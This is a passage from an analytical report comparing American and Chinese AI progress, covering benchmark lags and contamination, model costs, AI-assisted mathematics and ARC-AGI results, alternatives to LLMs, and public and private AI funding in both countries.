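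Nobody can convert 18 points into months without knowing how older American models score on the new tests, but Epoch AI's scores suggest an upper limit on the lag. Kimi K3 matched American models released in February and March 2026, so if China had made no progress after July, its lag in early December would have been nine or ten months. MiniMax-M4 and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro are presumably better than Kimi K3, which would make the real lag shorter. This fits with *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which warned on 27 November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

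A Chinese lag of six to eight months in December seems most likely, which would be close to the average since 2023. R1 and Kimi K3 both brought China unusually close to the frontier, but American companies pulled away again within months each time. Two episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to predict when China will overtake by extrapolating from the latest narrowing. In July, scaling01 extrapolated from Artificial Analysis's index and got late 2027. The same extrapolation from Epoch AI's index did not show China overtaking at all.

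China also has several companies that could produce the next jump. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have each held the top Chinese score on Epoch AI's index at some point since the start of 2025. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judges the gap between Chinese companies to be much narrower than the one between China and the United States. An American company that watches only last year's Chinese leader may therefore be surprised by a different one.

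### Contaminated tests and interested evaluators

A test is contaminated if a model has seen its questions, or close copies of them, during training. This can happen by accident, since many benchmarks are on the internet, or because a developer trains for the test. A score on a contaminated test measures memory as well as ability, so evaluators increasingly keep some questions private.

Chinese models tend to do worse on private tests. V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but it was far behind on PortBench and the abstract reasoning test, both of which are private. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored about 42 per cent on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6's 60 per cent.

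This pattern may be a sign of contamination, but it could also arise because the public tests are mostly older and easier, so weaker models from either country do well on them. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had almost the same profile as V4, with at least 90 per cent on each of the mathematics tests, 41 per cent on PortBench and 32 per cent in cybersecurity. Contamination may well explain some of the gap between Chinese developers' results and CAISI's, but the amount can't be determined from these scores.

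CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Its announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, which tested more than ability, emphasised "shortcomings and risks", including censorship and threats to national security. However, it chose its benchmarks for V4 before seeing the results, published its formula, and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Epoch AI, which isn't part of any government, found a lag at least as long.

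The Artificial Analysis index may favour American models in a less obvious way. In the version the company describes, 15 per cent of the score comes from long office projects that AI models help to grade, and all of these judges are from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using several judges reduces the risk that one will favour models from its own company, but they could all still prefer the style of American models. The effect can't be very large, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 came second on an earlier version of this test. The index is also almost entirely in English, and the Chinese telecommunications expert Yu Xiaohui told China Daily that Chinese models can be better at tasks in Chinese.

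China Daily is a state newspaper and has an interest in reporting good news about Chinese technology, but the experts it quotes are fairly candid. Yu said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use, and that China was behind in original innovation. The developers' figures deserve the most suspicion, because companies in both countries choose which results to publish.

### Cost

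A model that is slightly worse but much cheaper can be the better choice for most customers, and low cost was for some time the main advantage of Chinese models. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent above it.

Chinese models' cost advantage has since shrunk or disappeared. After price cuts in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less per task than DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro and was nearly as capable, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. Huxiu reports that by December, an average task on Artificial Analysis's index cost $1.01 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $5.08 with GLM-5.4, which scored 15 points lower.

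The cost of a task depends on how much text a model generates and the price of each word, so a model with low prices can still be expensive if it reasons at length. Prices are also an imperfect guide to efficiency, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. Organisations that run an open-weight model on their own machines pay for hardware and electricity instead, so the comparison may be different for them.

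### Unreleased models

These estimates compare only models that companies have released or let evaluators test. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is larger than the measured one.

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how large the error is. Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The first generally available model to score as high was GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released about two months later, on 23 April. If American companies usually had a two-month head start like this and Chinese companies released everything immediately, Kimi K3's lag would have been six or seven months instead of four or five.

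scaling01 thinks the measured lag is too short for this reason, and adds that American companies spend longer on safety testing, which could be worth another month. But Mythos Preview may be an unusual case, because Anthropic restricted it over fears about its hacking ability. Chinese companies have unreleased models too.

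## Whether large language models are the road to AGI

The claim that American money is misdirected depends on LLMs falling short of AGI. In 2025 most researchers who gave an opinion expected that scaling alone would not produce AGI. LLM-based systems have since settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics and solved puzzles that they could not solve months earlier. They often used the kind of symbolic software that critics had recommended, so the results partly support both sides.

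### What researchers doubted in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report it published in March 2025. TechSpot reported that 76 per cent thought adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

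The 76 per cent is probably a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could skip any topic. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions about reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those about embodied AI. If the share for AGI was somewhere in that range, between about 110 and 200 people gave the sceptical answer. Most were presumably academics, who saw less of the companies' unreleased work but also had less of a financial stake in it.

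The survey asked about scaling up current AI approaches, so someone who expected LLMs to reach AGI with one or two additions could truthfully answer "unlikely". The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers thought new ideas were necessary, but poor evidence that they would have moved funding out of LLMs.

Of the respondents who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques behind human-level reasoning. AAAI's panel of 24 researchers complained that LLMs' reasoning is only plausible, whereas formal logic guarantees a correct conclusion from correct premises.

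The Decoder summarises the panel's other technical objections. LLMs plan badly over long periods. They can't learn continuously, since their parameters normally stay fixed after training, and they lack a structured memory of particular events. They are also weak at reasoning about causes and at dealing with the physical world. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI traces the last two weaknesses to passive learning. Writers leave out everyday knowledge they assume readers share, and a system that only reads or watches can't test what would happen if it acted differently, as a robot can by pushing a cup. But the chapter says a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes.

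### Mathematics and the doubt about reasoning

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis tightly limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checkers.

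Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two major problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a total, such as profit, under constraints such as limited labour and materials. The constraints define a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. If there is a best solution, there is usually one at a corner, and the widely used simplex method searches for it by moving from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path joins any two corners of such a shape, with the number of edges on the path never exceeding some fixed polynomial in *n*, the number of sides, and *d*, the number of dimensions.

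OpenAI's model constructed shapes that break every such limit. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this rules out a polynomial-time simplex method of the traditional kind, which visits only exact corners. The practical effect is small, because real simplex software uses many tricks that the traditional method doesn't include, and the smallest shape in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions. OpenAI's other result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow with the number of digits in the data.

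*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October, mostly on theoretical computer science and combinatorics. The mathematician Gil Kalai sees major AI-driven results in every area of mathematics, and notes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that many of them answer questions he had posed or studied.

These results make it hard to maintain Zhu Songchun's claim that LLM-based systems can't reason mathematically. They also address the panel's complaint about guarantees, but the guarantee comes from Lean, which is symbolic software. An LLM's faulty arguments do no harm if a checker rejects them all. The 61.8 per cent who wanted a large symbolic component could reasonably count the Riemann proof in their favour.

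The results in mathematics leave other doubts unresolved. People still chose the problems and steered some of the work. Alpöge began with an easier setting, then directed the search towards one in which two ideas could perhaps be combined. He says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed how much its researchers steered the work on that conjecture. People also expect a great mathematician to be able to explain a proof as well as find it, and no one has produced a readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000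 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

A bigger limitation is that few kinds of work have a checker like Lean. A manager who wants to know whether a reorganisation was a good idea may have to wait two years and still not be sure. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) predicted that the model would do best where answers can be verified and would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

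### Long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles

Software work tests planning over hours, and LLM agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day, but they are much less reliable than that suggests. According to Huxiu's figures, Astra completes 12-hour tasks half the time, but 80 per cent success is possible only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. If Astra made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its chance of success would fall exponentially with task length, and it would complete tasks of nearly four hours (12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) 80 per cent of the time. The real figure is less than a third of that. Astra presumably fails some fairly short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, so better long-range planning wouldn't be enough to make it dependable.

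ARC-AGI-2, another of François Chollet's tests, was designed to be hard to pass by memorising. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Scores rose sharply in about a year. The figures in the table come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a copy of ARC Prize's results on Longterm Wiki; There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*; and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The systems did not all face the same set of puzzles, and contest entries had to run offline on limited hardware.

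| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Winner of the annual contest | 24% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that repeatedly refines its answers | 54% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% |
| December 2026 | Winner of the annual contest | 91.25% |

The rise suggests that LLMs can handle unfamiliar rules, at least when the puzzle supplies all the information. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, a system sees only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 per cent with the organisers' standard software, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per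 cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, as Faisal reports.

The importance of preserved reasoning is relevant to the objection about continual learning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations instead of losing them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked contest entry that goes further, with agents that record confirmed rules, discarded hypotheses and reusable scripts in files and consult them later. No agent changes the LLM's parameters in response to the games.

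A notebook is evidently enough for nine hours of games, but it may not be enough for a job, where much of what people learn is hard to write down. The AI that ran a San Francisco shop had months to learn from its mistakes and still did badly, though one shop is weak evidence. The games also provide almost no evidence of how well an AI would do in the physical world, since they have exact rules and don't change until the player moves.

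### What the alternatives have achieved

LeCun's preferred alternative is a world model that learns from video. Such a system compresses each image into a list of numbers, *z*, that keeps what matters and drops unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. A second network, *F*, predicts the next list from the current one and an action *a*. To reach a goal, the system compresses a picture of the goal into *z*\* and searches for the actions that bring *F*(*z*, *a*) as close as possible to *z*\*. It carries out the first action, processes a new image and plans again.

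Meta tested this idea in June 2025, while LeCun still worked there. It trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. Robot arms using the model could then pick up new objects in unfamiliar surroundings and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but most chores involve many steps. If each step succeeded 80 per cent of the time, a ten-step chore would succeed 11 per cent of the time. Reaching 90 per cent overall would require about 99 per cent on each step. LeCun's AMI Labs is continuing this line of work. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, instead generates the images themselves, so a user can explore an invented scene for a few minutes. In China, Tencent has published models that build explorable scenes.

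Engineers train embodied AI by having a robot attempt a task many times, often in simulation first, and reinforcing the movements that work, or by using recordings of people operating robots. Some of the best-known results in the field come from adding a language model. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it to produce robot movements as if they were words. The result, RT-2, succeeded in 62 per cent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, also built its GO-1 robot controller around a model trained on images and text. In March 2025 the company reported an average success rate of 78 per cent on five tasks, compared with 46 per cent for the best earlier system it tested.

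Brain-inspired AI is designed to use less computation. A spiking neuron adds up its inputs over time, sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold and then resets, so most neurons are idle at any moment. These networks are hard to train because backpropagation relies on outputs that change smoothly, and the pulses are all-or-nothing. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation announced SpikingBrain, which kept about 69 per cent of its units silent. It began answering a prompt of four million word fragments more than 100 times faster than a conventional model. But much of the speed came from a more efficient way of handling long inputs, and the researchers made the smaller version by converting one of Alibaba's Qwen models. SpikingBrain is therefore an LLM with brain-like features. In the United States, Intel's Hala Point machine has 1.15 billion artificial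 neurons, but it is a research platform for efficient computing.

Symbolic AI has the clearest test scores. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a system without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples with few errors, on the principle that the best explanation is the one that compresses the data most. It scored 13.33 per cent on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which cost $0.000035 each to run. The system that won the 2025 contest cost about 5,700 times as much per puzzle. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.53 per cent.

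Small neural networks can also do surprisingly well. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, according to Faisal. Frieder's system, which uses an LLM with over 2,000 times as many parameters, scored 87.22 per cent on the same leaderboard. The small systems score much higher per parameter, but nobody has shown that they would keep this advantage if they were made large enough to compete.

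### How separate the methods still are

By late 2026 the strongest systems no longer fit neatly on one side of the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track changes. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, though he wanted to know how robust the ability was.

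*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best measure of how much symbolic methods can add. The software has an LLM decide which coloured cells are objects and write a program that predicts how they will change. It tests the program against everything the LLM has observed, and the LLM revises the program when a prediction fails. The LLM then uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 per cent on the public games without this software and 95.35 per cent with it. The comparison slightly favours the software, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which Sol did badly and kept the better score, but that can't account for most of the 82-point difference.

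So the critics were right that LLMs needed more than scale. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) still thought that AGI required new ideas, and some of the ideas that helped most in 2026 were the kind the critics had recommended. Small teams and university researchers produced some of these ideas, which supports the case for funding a variety of research.

It gives much less support to the claim that American companies have backed the wrong method. The portfolio argument depends on the probability that scaling LLMs is enough for AGI. If "scaling LLMs" means text prediction alone, the probability is close to zero, but no leading company is betting on that. If it includes reinforcement learning, external memory, proof checkers and programs that the model writes for itself, the probability is a good deal higher than it looked in early 2025. The companies said to have neglected these additions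 have been among the first to use them, and the additions work better when the underlying LLM is stronger.

The doubts about the physical world and continual learning have held up best. RT-2 and GO-1 suggest that LLM methods can help robots, but their success rates are far too low for a robot working unsupervised in someone's home. A system good enough at programming and mathematics might solve both problems itself, though that depends on how well AI can invent new training methods.

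### What would vindicate the critics

A rival method would have to do something important that LLM-based systems can't do with similar resources, though it wouldn't have to match them at everything. It would also have to keep improving as its developers gave it more data and compute. Otherwise it might be another clever small system that stops improving at 35 per cent.

Strong evidence for LeCun's view would be a robot that learned mostly from video and could do unfamiliar chores in homes it had never seen, succeeding nine times out of ten where robots built on language models usually failed. For brain-inspired AI, it would be a spiking network, trained from scratch rather than converted from an LLM, that matched a current frontier model on a tenth of the energy. The objection about continual learning would be much stronger if a system got steadily better at a job for a year by changing its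 own parameters, without losing older skills, while an LLM that kept notes stopped improving after a few weeks.

ARC-AGI-4, which the organisers plan to launch in early 2027, may provide another test. According to Faisal, it will include tasks that require new ideas as well as the application of known ones. If LLM-based systems stay near zero for years and a different design does well, the critics will have a much stronger case. Low early scores may not mean much, because scores on the previous version stayed below 1 per cent for only a few months.

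Even a clear success for another method might not show that the United States was losing its lead. If Google DeepMind achieved it, the critics would be right about LLMs but wrong about American companies. If it came from AMI Labs, which is based in Paris, neither the United States nor China could take much credit. The prediction that China will benefit would hold only if the result came from somewhere like Zhu's institute in Beijing and American companies took long enough to reproduce it for the delay to matter.

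## Where American and Chinese money goes

American companies and investors spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, and a larger share of their money goes to the kind of AI that includes LLMs. They probably outspend China on other kinds of AI as well. The American weak point is public research. Congress has mostly protected the research budget, but the National Science Foundation (NSF) held back some of the money Congress voted for 2026.

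### Private money

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. These totals cover venture capital and similar deals, but not what established companies spend from their own revenue, such as the $650 billion that Chan says four American companies planned to spend in 2026, or Alibaba's $53 billion over three years.

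The ratio exaggerates the American advantage because China relies less on venture capital. Alibaba pays for its own models, and the state invests in many AI companies. Spending on AI chips is probably a better guide to what each country can build. AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on them as American companies did in 2025.

Stanford HAI also counts generative AI separately, which helps test the portfolio argument. Generative AI systems produce text, images or video, so they include LLMs.

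| Private investment in 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 to 1 |
| All other AI | $122.2 billion | $10.9 billion | 11 to 1 |
| Total | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

Generative AI received 57 per cent of the American money and 12 per cent of the Chinese money. This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's complaint about a herd. The American money is also concentrated in California, where companies received $218 billion of the total, according to The Next Web (2026). But American companies outside generative AI still raised 11 times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

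Most of that $122 billion has little to do with AGI, because the total includes funding for companies that apply existing AI to ordinary business problems. Some of it does pay for alternatives, such as Physical Intelligence's general-purpose control software for robots. The company raised $600 million in November 2025. The Chinese percentage is also misleadingly low, because the figures exclude the LLM development that Alibaba funds itself.

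### What the administration requested, Congress enacted and NSF paid

NSF is the agency that matters most to critics such as Laye, who want more public research. The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The table's budget figures come from NSF, COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The grant counts come from AIMBE (2026), an organisation of biomedical engineers, and from 文's *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (2026), which relays a report in *Nature*. American fiscal years begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

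| Fiscal year | Administration's request | Congress | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion (under Biden) | $8.8 billion enacted | 8,377 |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion enacted | about 6,100 |
| 2027 | $4.0 billion | House bill $7.0 billion, Senate draft $8.8 billion | not yet known |

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by late November 2026, and a stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December. Under the administration's request, NSF would award about 2,100 research grants a year, down from 5,800 in 2025, and the share of applicants who succeed would fall from 18 to 7 per cent. Congress refused a nearly identical request for 2026, so a cut that deep seems unlikely.

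Research money in an enacted budget may not reach laboratories, because the agency still has to spend it. NSF withheld $1.4 billion of its 2026 research money, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). It was on course to award 46 per cent fewer new grants than its average for 2021 to 2024, and the fewest since the early 1980s.

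Some of this may be less harmful to AI than it sounds. In August an NSF employee told *Nature* that most of the $1 billion then set aside was for a programme on major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. NSF's research money also stays available for two years, so the agency could still award it in fiscal 2027.

Part of the fall in new grants comes from a change in accounting. NSF used to pay a typical three-year grant in annual instalments, and now it usually pays the whole sum at the start. During the changeover, it has to pay for new grants in full while still paying instalments on old ones, so it can start fewer. Once the old grants are paid off, the same budget will support as many new grants as before, because paying one instalment on each of three years' grants costs the same as paying for one year's grants in full. This part of the fall should therefore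 reverse, but money that NSF withholds is a real cut until it reaches researchers.

The administration says it wants bolder science. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that fewer grants were going to groundbreaking or unusual ideas (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). LeCun says something similar about Silicon Valley. To fix this, the administration proposes letting political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects get federal money. Appointees seem unlikely to be more willing than scientists to back an obscure theory of intelligence, and they might well prefer whatever the White House has already named as a priority.

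### Federal money for AI research

The administration's 2026 budget requested $2.8 billion for AI research across the government, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The request covers NSF, the Defense Department (including DARPA), the Energy Department and nine other departments and agencies. The four companies that planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 would spend $2.8 billion in about a day and a half. Actual federal funding for 2026 may be higher than the request, because Congress gave NSF more than twice what the administration requested.

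NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025, and the administration requested $655 million for 2027. That 32 per cent cut is smaller than the 55 per cent cut to the agency as a whole, so AI would get a larger share of a much smaller budget. The computer science directorate, which funds much of the basic work behind AI, would lose 63 per cent of its budget.

NSF has moved money away from basic research. Its research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that its six traditional research directorates together lost 16 per cent. Biology lost 27 per cent, while a newer directorate that helps turn research into products gained 46 per cent. If AGI comes from studying the brain, the biology budget matters as well as the AI budget.

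Recent federal projects mostly support the use of AI or work on existing methods, rather than the search for a successor to LLMs. NSF announced $100 million for five national AI research institutes and the hub that coordinates them. Their topics include materials discovery, education and collaboration between people and AI. NSF also put $75 million, alongside $77 million from Nvidia, into open AI models for science.

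NSF also pays for shared computing, which matters because few universities can afford many advanced chips. Its National AI Research Resource pilot gives academics access to compute. This kind of infrastructure and support for new AI researchers together account for about $700 million a year, according to *NSF Brief February 2026* from AAU, an association of research universities. The 2027 budget request includes $81 million to continue building a large computing facility for all fields of science.

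The Genesis Mission, a White House effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI, had no defined budget when the administration announced it in November 2025. In July 2026 Kratsios pledged $5 billion for AI in science. But the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and the administration expects total federal research funding to fall, so most of it would otherwise have gone to other research. It will also go mainly to using AI in fields such as physics and biology, so researchers who believe that LLMs can't reach AGI would get very little of it.

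The Energy Department, whose national laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, has done better than NSF. Congress raised the department's Office of Science budget from $8.24 billion to $8.4 billion in 2026, although the administration had wanted to cut it by more than $1 billion (Mervis, 2026, *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*). For 2027 the administration requested 10 per cent more for the whole department, and AI was among the programmes it favoured, according to R&D World.

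DARPA's money comes through the Pentagon. The administration's 2027 request would cut the Pentagon's basic research by 9 per cent, to $2.1 billion, and its applied research by 15 per cent, to $6.1 billion, based on figures in the University of Washington's *More Information on the Administration Budget Request* (2026). Only part of this money is for AI. Still, military agencies have often paid for ideas that companies found too speculative, so cuts there could harm unconventional AI research as much as cuts at NSF.

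### Chinese state money

China's government invests in companies through guidance funds, which officials set up both to make a profit and to serve national priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. Adding the full $184 billion to Chinese private investment since 2013 would bring the total to about $316 billion, against $757 billion of private investment in the United States. The American advantage would then be 2.4 to one instead of 5.7 to one. This comparison is rough because the periods differ and some deals may appear in both totals.

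State investment has continued since 2023. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. If the fund spends its money evenly over ten years and puts half into AI (both guesses), it would add about $7 billion a year, roughly 1% of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

Chinese local governments help too, often by making compute cheaper. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers that AI companies could spend on compute. Such a subsidy doesn't favour new methods, since a company training an ordinary LLM needs more compute than a laboratory working on spiking neurons and would probably use more of the vouchers.

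China's overall research spending doesn't favour basic science either. Its statistics bureau put national spending on research and development at 3.61 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) in 2024, of which 6.9 per cent went to basic research. The American share is about 15 per cent. Chinese spending on basic research has been growing quickly, but the United States still spends considerably more.

The only figure for methods other than LLMs is Hannas's rough estimate that they may get 30 to 40 per cent of Chinese government spending on AGI. Nobody has published the total spending. As an illustration, the guidance funds' $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year, and 30 to 40 per cent of that is $2.3 to $3.1 billion. The United States would match this if about 2 per cent of the $122 billion that investors put into other kinds of AI in 2025 went to serious alternatives to LLMs. The Chinese figure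 could easily be several times higher today, since the funds surely spent most of their money in the later years, but even then the United States would need only 5 or 10 per cent.

The available figures support the claim that American money is more concentrated than Chinese money, but not the stronger claim that China spends more on the alternatives. If one of the alternatives turned out to be necessary, which country spends more on them would matter most.

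### Who paid for the ideas behind today's models

Supporters of public research say that AI companies depend on ideas that taxpayers funded, so the United States will eventually lose its lead if it cuts that research. AIMBE, for example, says that NSF funding built the foundation for technologies including ChatGPT. That claim is hard to test because it is so broad, and the history of particular methods is more informative.

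The transformer design behind LLMs relies on a mechanism called attention. Early translation networks encoded each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, which lost detail when the sentence was long. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working at the University of Montreal, gave the network access to the whole original sentence while it produced the translation. Before producing each new word, the network scores every word of the original for relevance, then averages the numbers that represent those words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Most of the funders acknowledged in their paper were Canadian public bodies. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer almost entirely out of attention, a design that suited chips that do many calculations at once. Google paid for that research, and private investors later paid OpenAI to scale up the transformer.

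Reinforcement learning, which has made LLMs much better at mathematics and programming, owes more to American taxpayers. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of the modern field at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s. The US Air Force paid for the project that included their early work, which explored a theory by one of its scientists, Harry Klopf, that individual neurons seek reward. Companies had no obvious reason to fund this research.

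Governments have also funded expensive failures. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers designed for logical reasoning. Many Americans feared that Japan would take the lead in AI, and DARPA responded with a programme that cost about $1 billion. Neither project came close to human-level AI. A determined government can still back the wrong alternative method, and China's institutes face the same risk.

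Industry produced 91.6 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of Stanford's figures. But universities still invent some of the methods that models use. One example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao, then at Stanford, and colleagues published in 2022. Attention compares every word fragment in a text with every other, so a text of 100,000 fragments produces 10 billion scores, which take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. FlashAttention works through the scores in blocks small enough for a chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. NSF was among the funders, and AI companies soon adopted the method.

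Universities are most likely to contribute ideas that work on a small scale first, such as FlashAttention, which needed clever programming more than a large data centre. Ideas that researchers can test only by training very large models mostly come from companies, as OpenAI's reasoning models did. Even some of the best-known work on alternatives to LLMs, such as V-JEPA 2 and Genie 3, came from Meta and Google. Shared computing would let universities try a wider range of ideas.

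The delay between a discovery and its use varies widely. The attention mechanism went from Montreal to Google in less than three years, while reinforcement learning took around four decades to become central to LLMs. The NSF cuts of 2025 and 2026 can hardly have affected the US lead yet, and most of the damage would probably appear in the 2030s. If AGI arrives by 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, the cuts will have made little difference to who builds it first.

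Public research can also speed up AI a great deal without giving any one country a lead, because anyone can use published results. Canada paid for much of the work on attention, American companies made most of the money from it, and DeepSeek's models use it too. Public research adds to an American lead mainly when American companies apply the results sooner than Chinese companies do, or hire the researchers who produced them.

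### Whether private money will last

Scaling depends on investors and companies continuing to pay for it, and AI shares fell sharply in late 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). But later in November investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's stock market listing, the largest such offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

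Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the risk. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which is about 3 per cent of revenue and easy to finance. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

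Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger worry. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Whether it can afford this depends almost entirely on how fast its revenue grows. Revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, down from 144 per cent in the second. The table shows how many years of revenue the commitments would equal after another year of growth at different rates.

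| Growth per quarter for the next year | Annual rate of revenue a year later | Commitments in years of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $68 billion | 13 |
| 20 per cent | $141 billion | 6 |
| 47 per cent | $317 billion | 3 |

Anthropic will make these payments over several years, and its revenue also has to cover other costs. The commitments look manageable if fast growth continues, but if growth stopped soon, Anthropic would have to renegotiate them or raise much more money.

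Cheap Chinese models could slow that growth by setting off the price wars that Marcus expects. This threat looked weaker by December 2026 than in the summer, because Chinese models had lost much of their cost advantage. Price competition now comes from American companies too, including Amazon, whose open-weight Ergo model costs a tenth as much as Claude Opus 5.5. A price war among American companies would hurt their investors, but it wouldn't by itself put China ahead.

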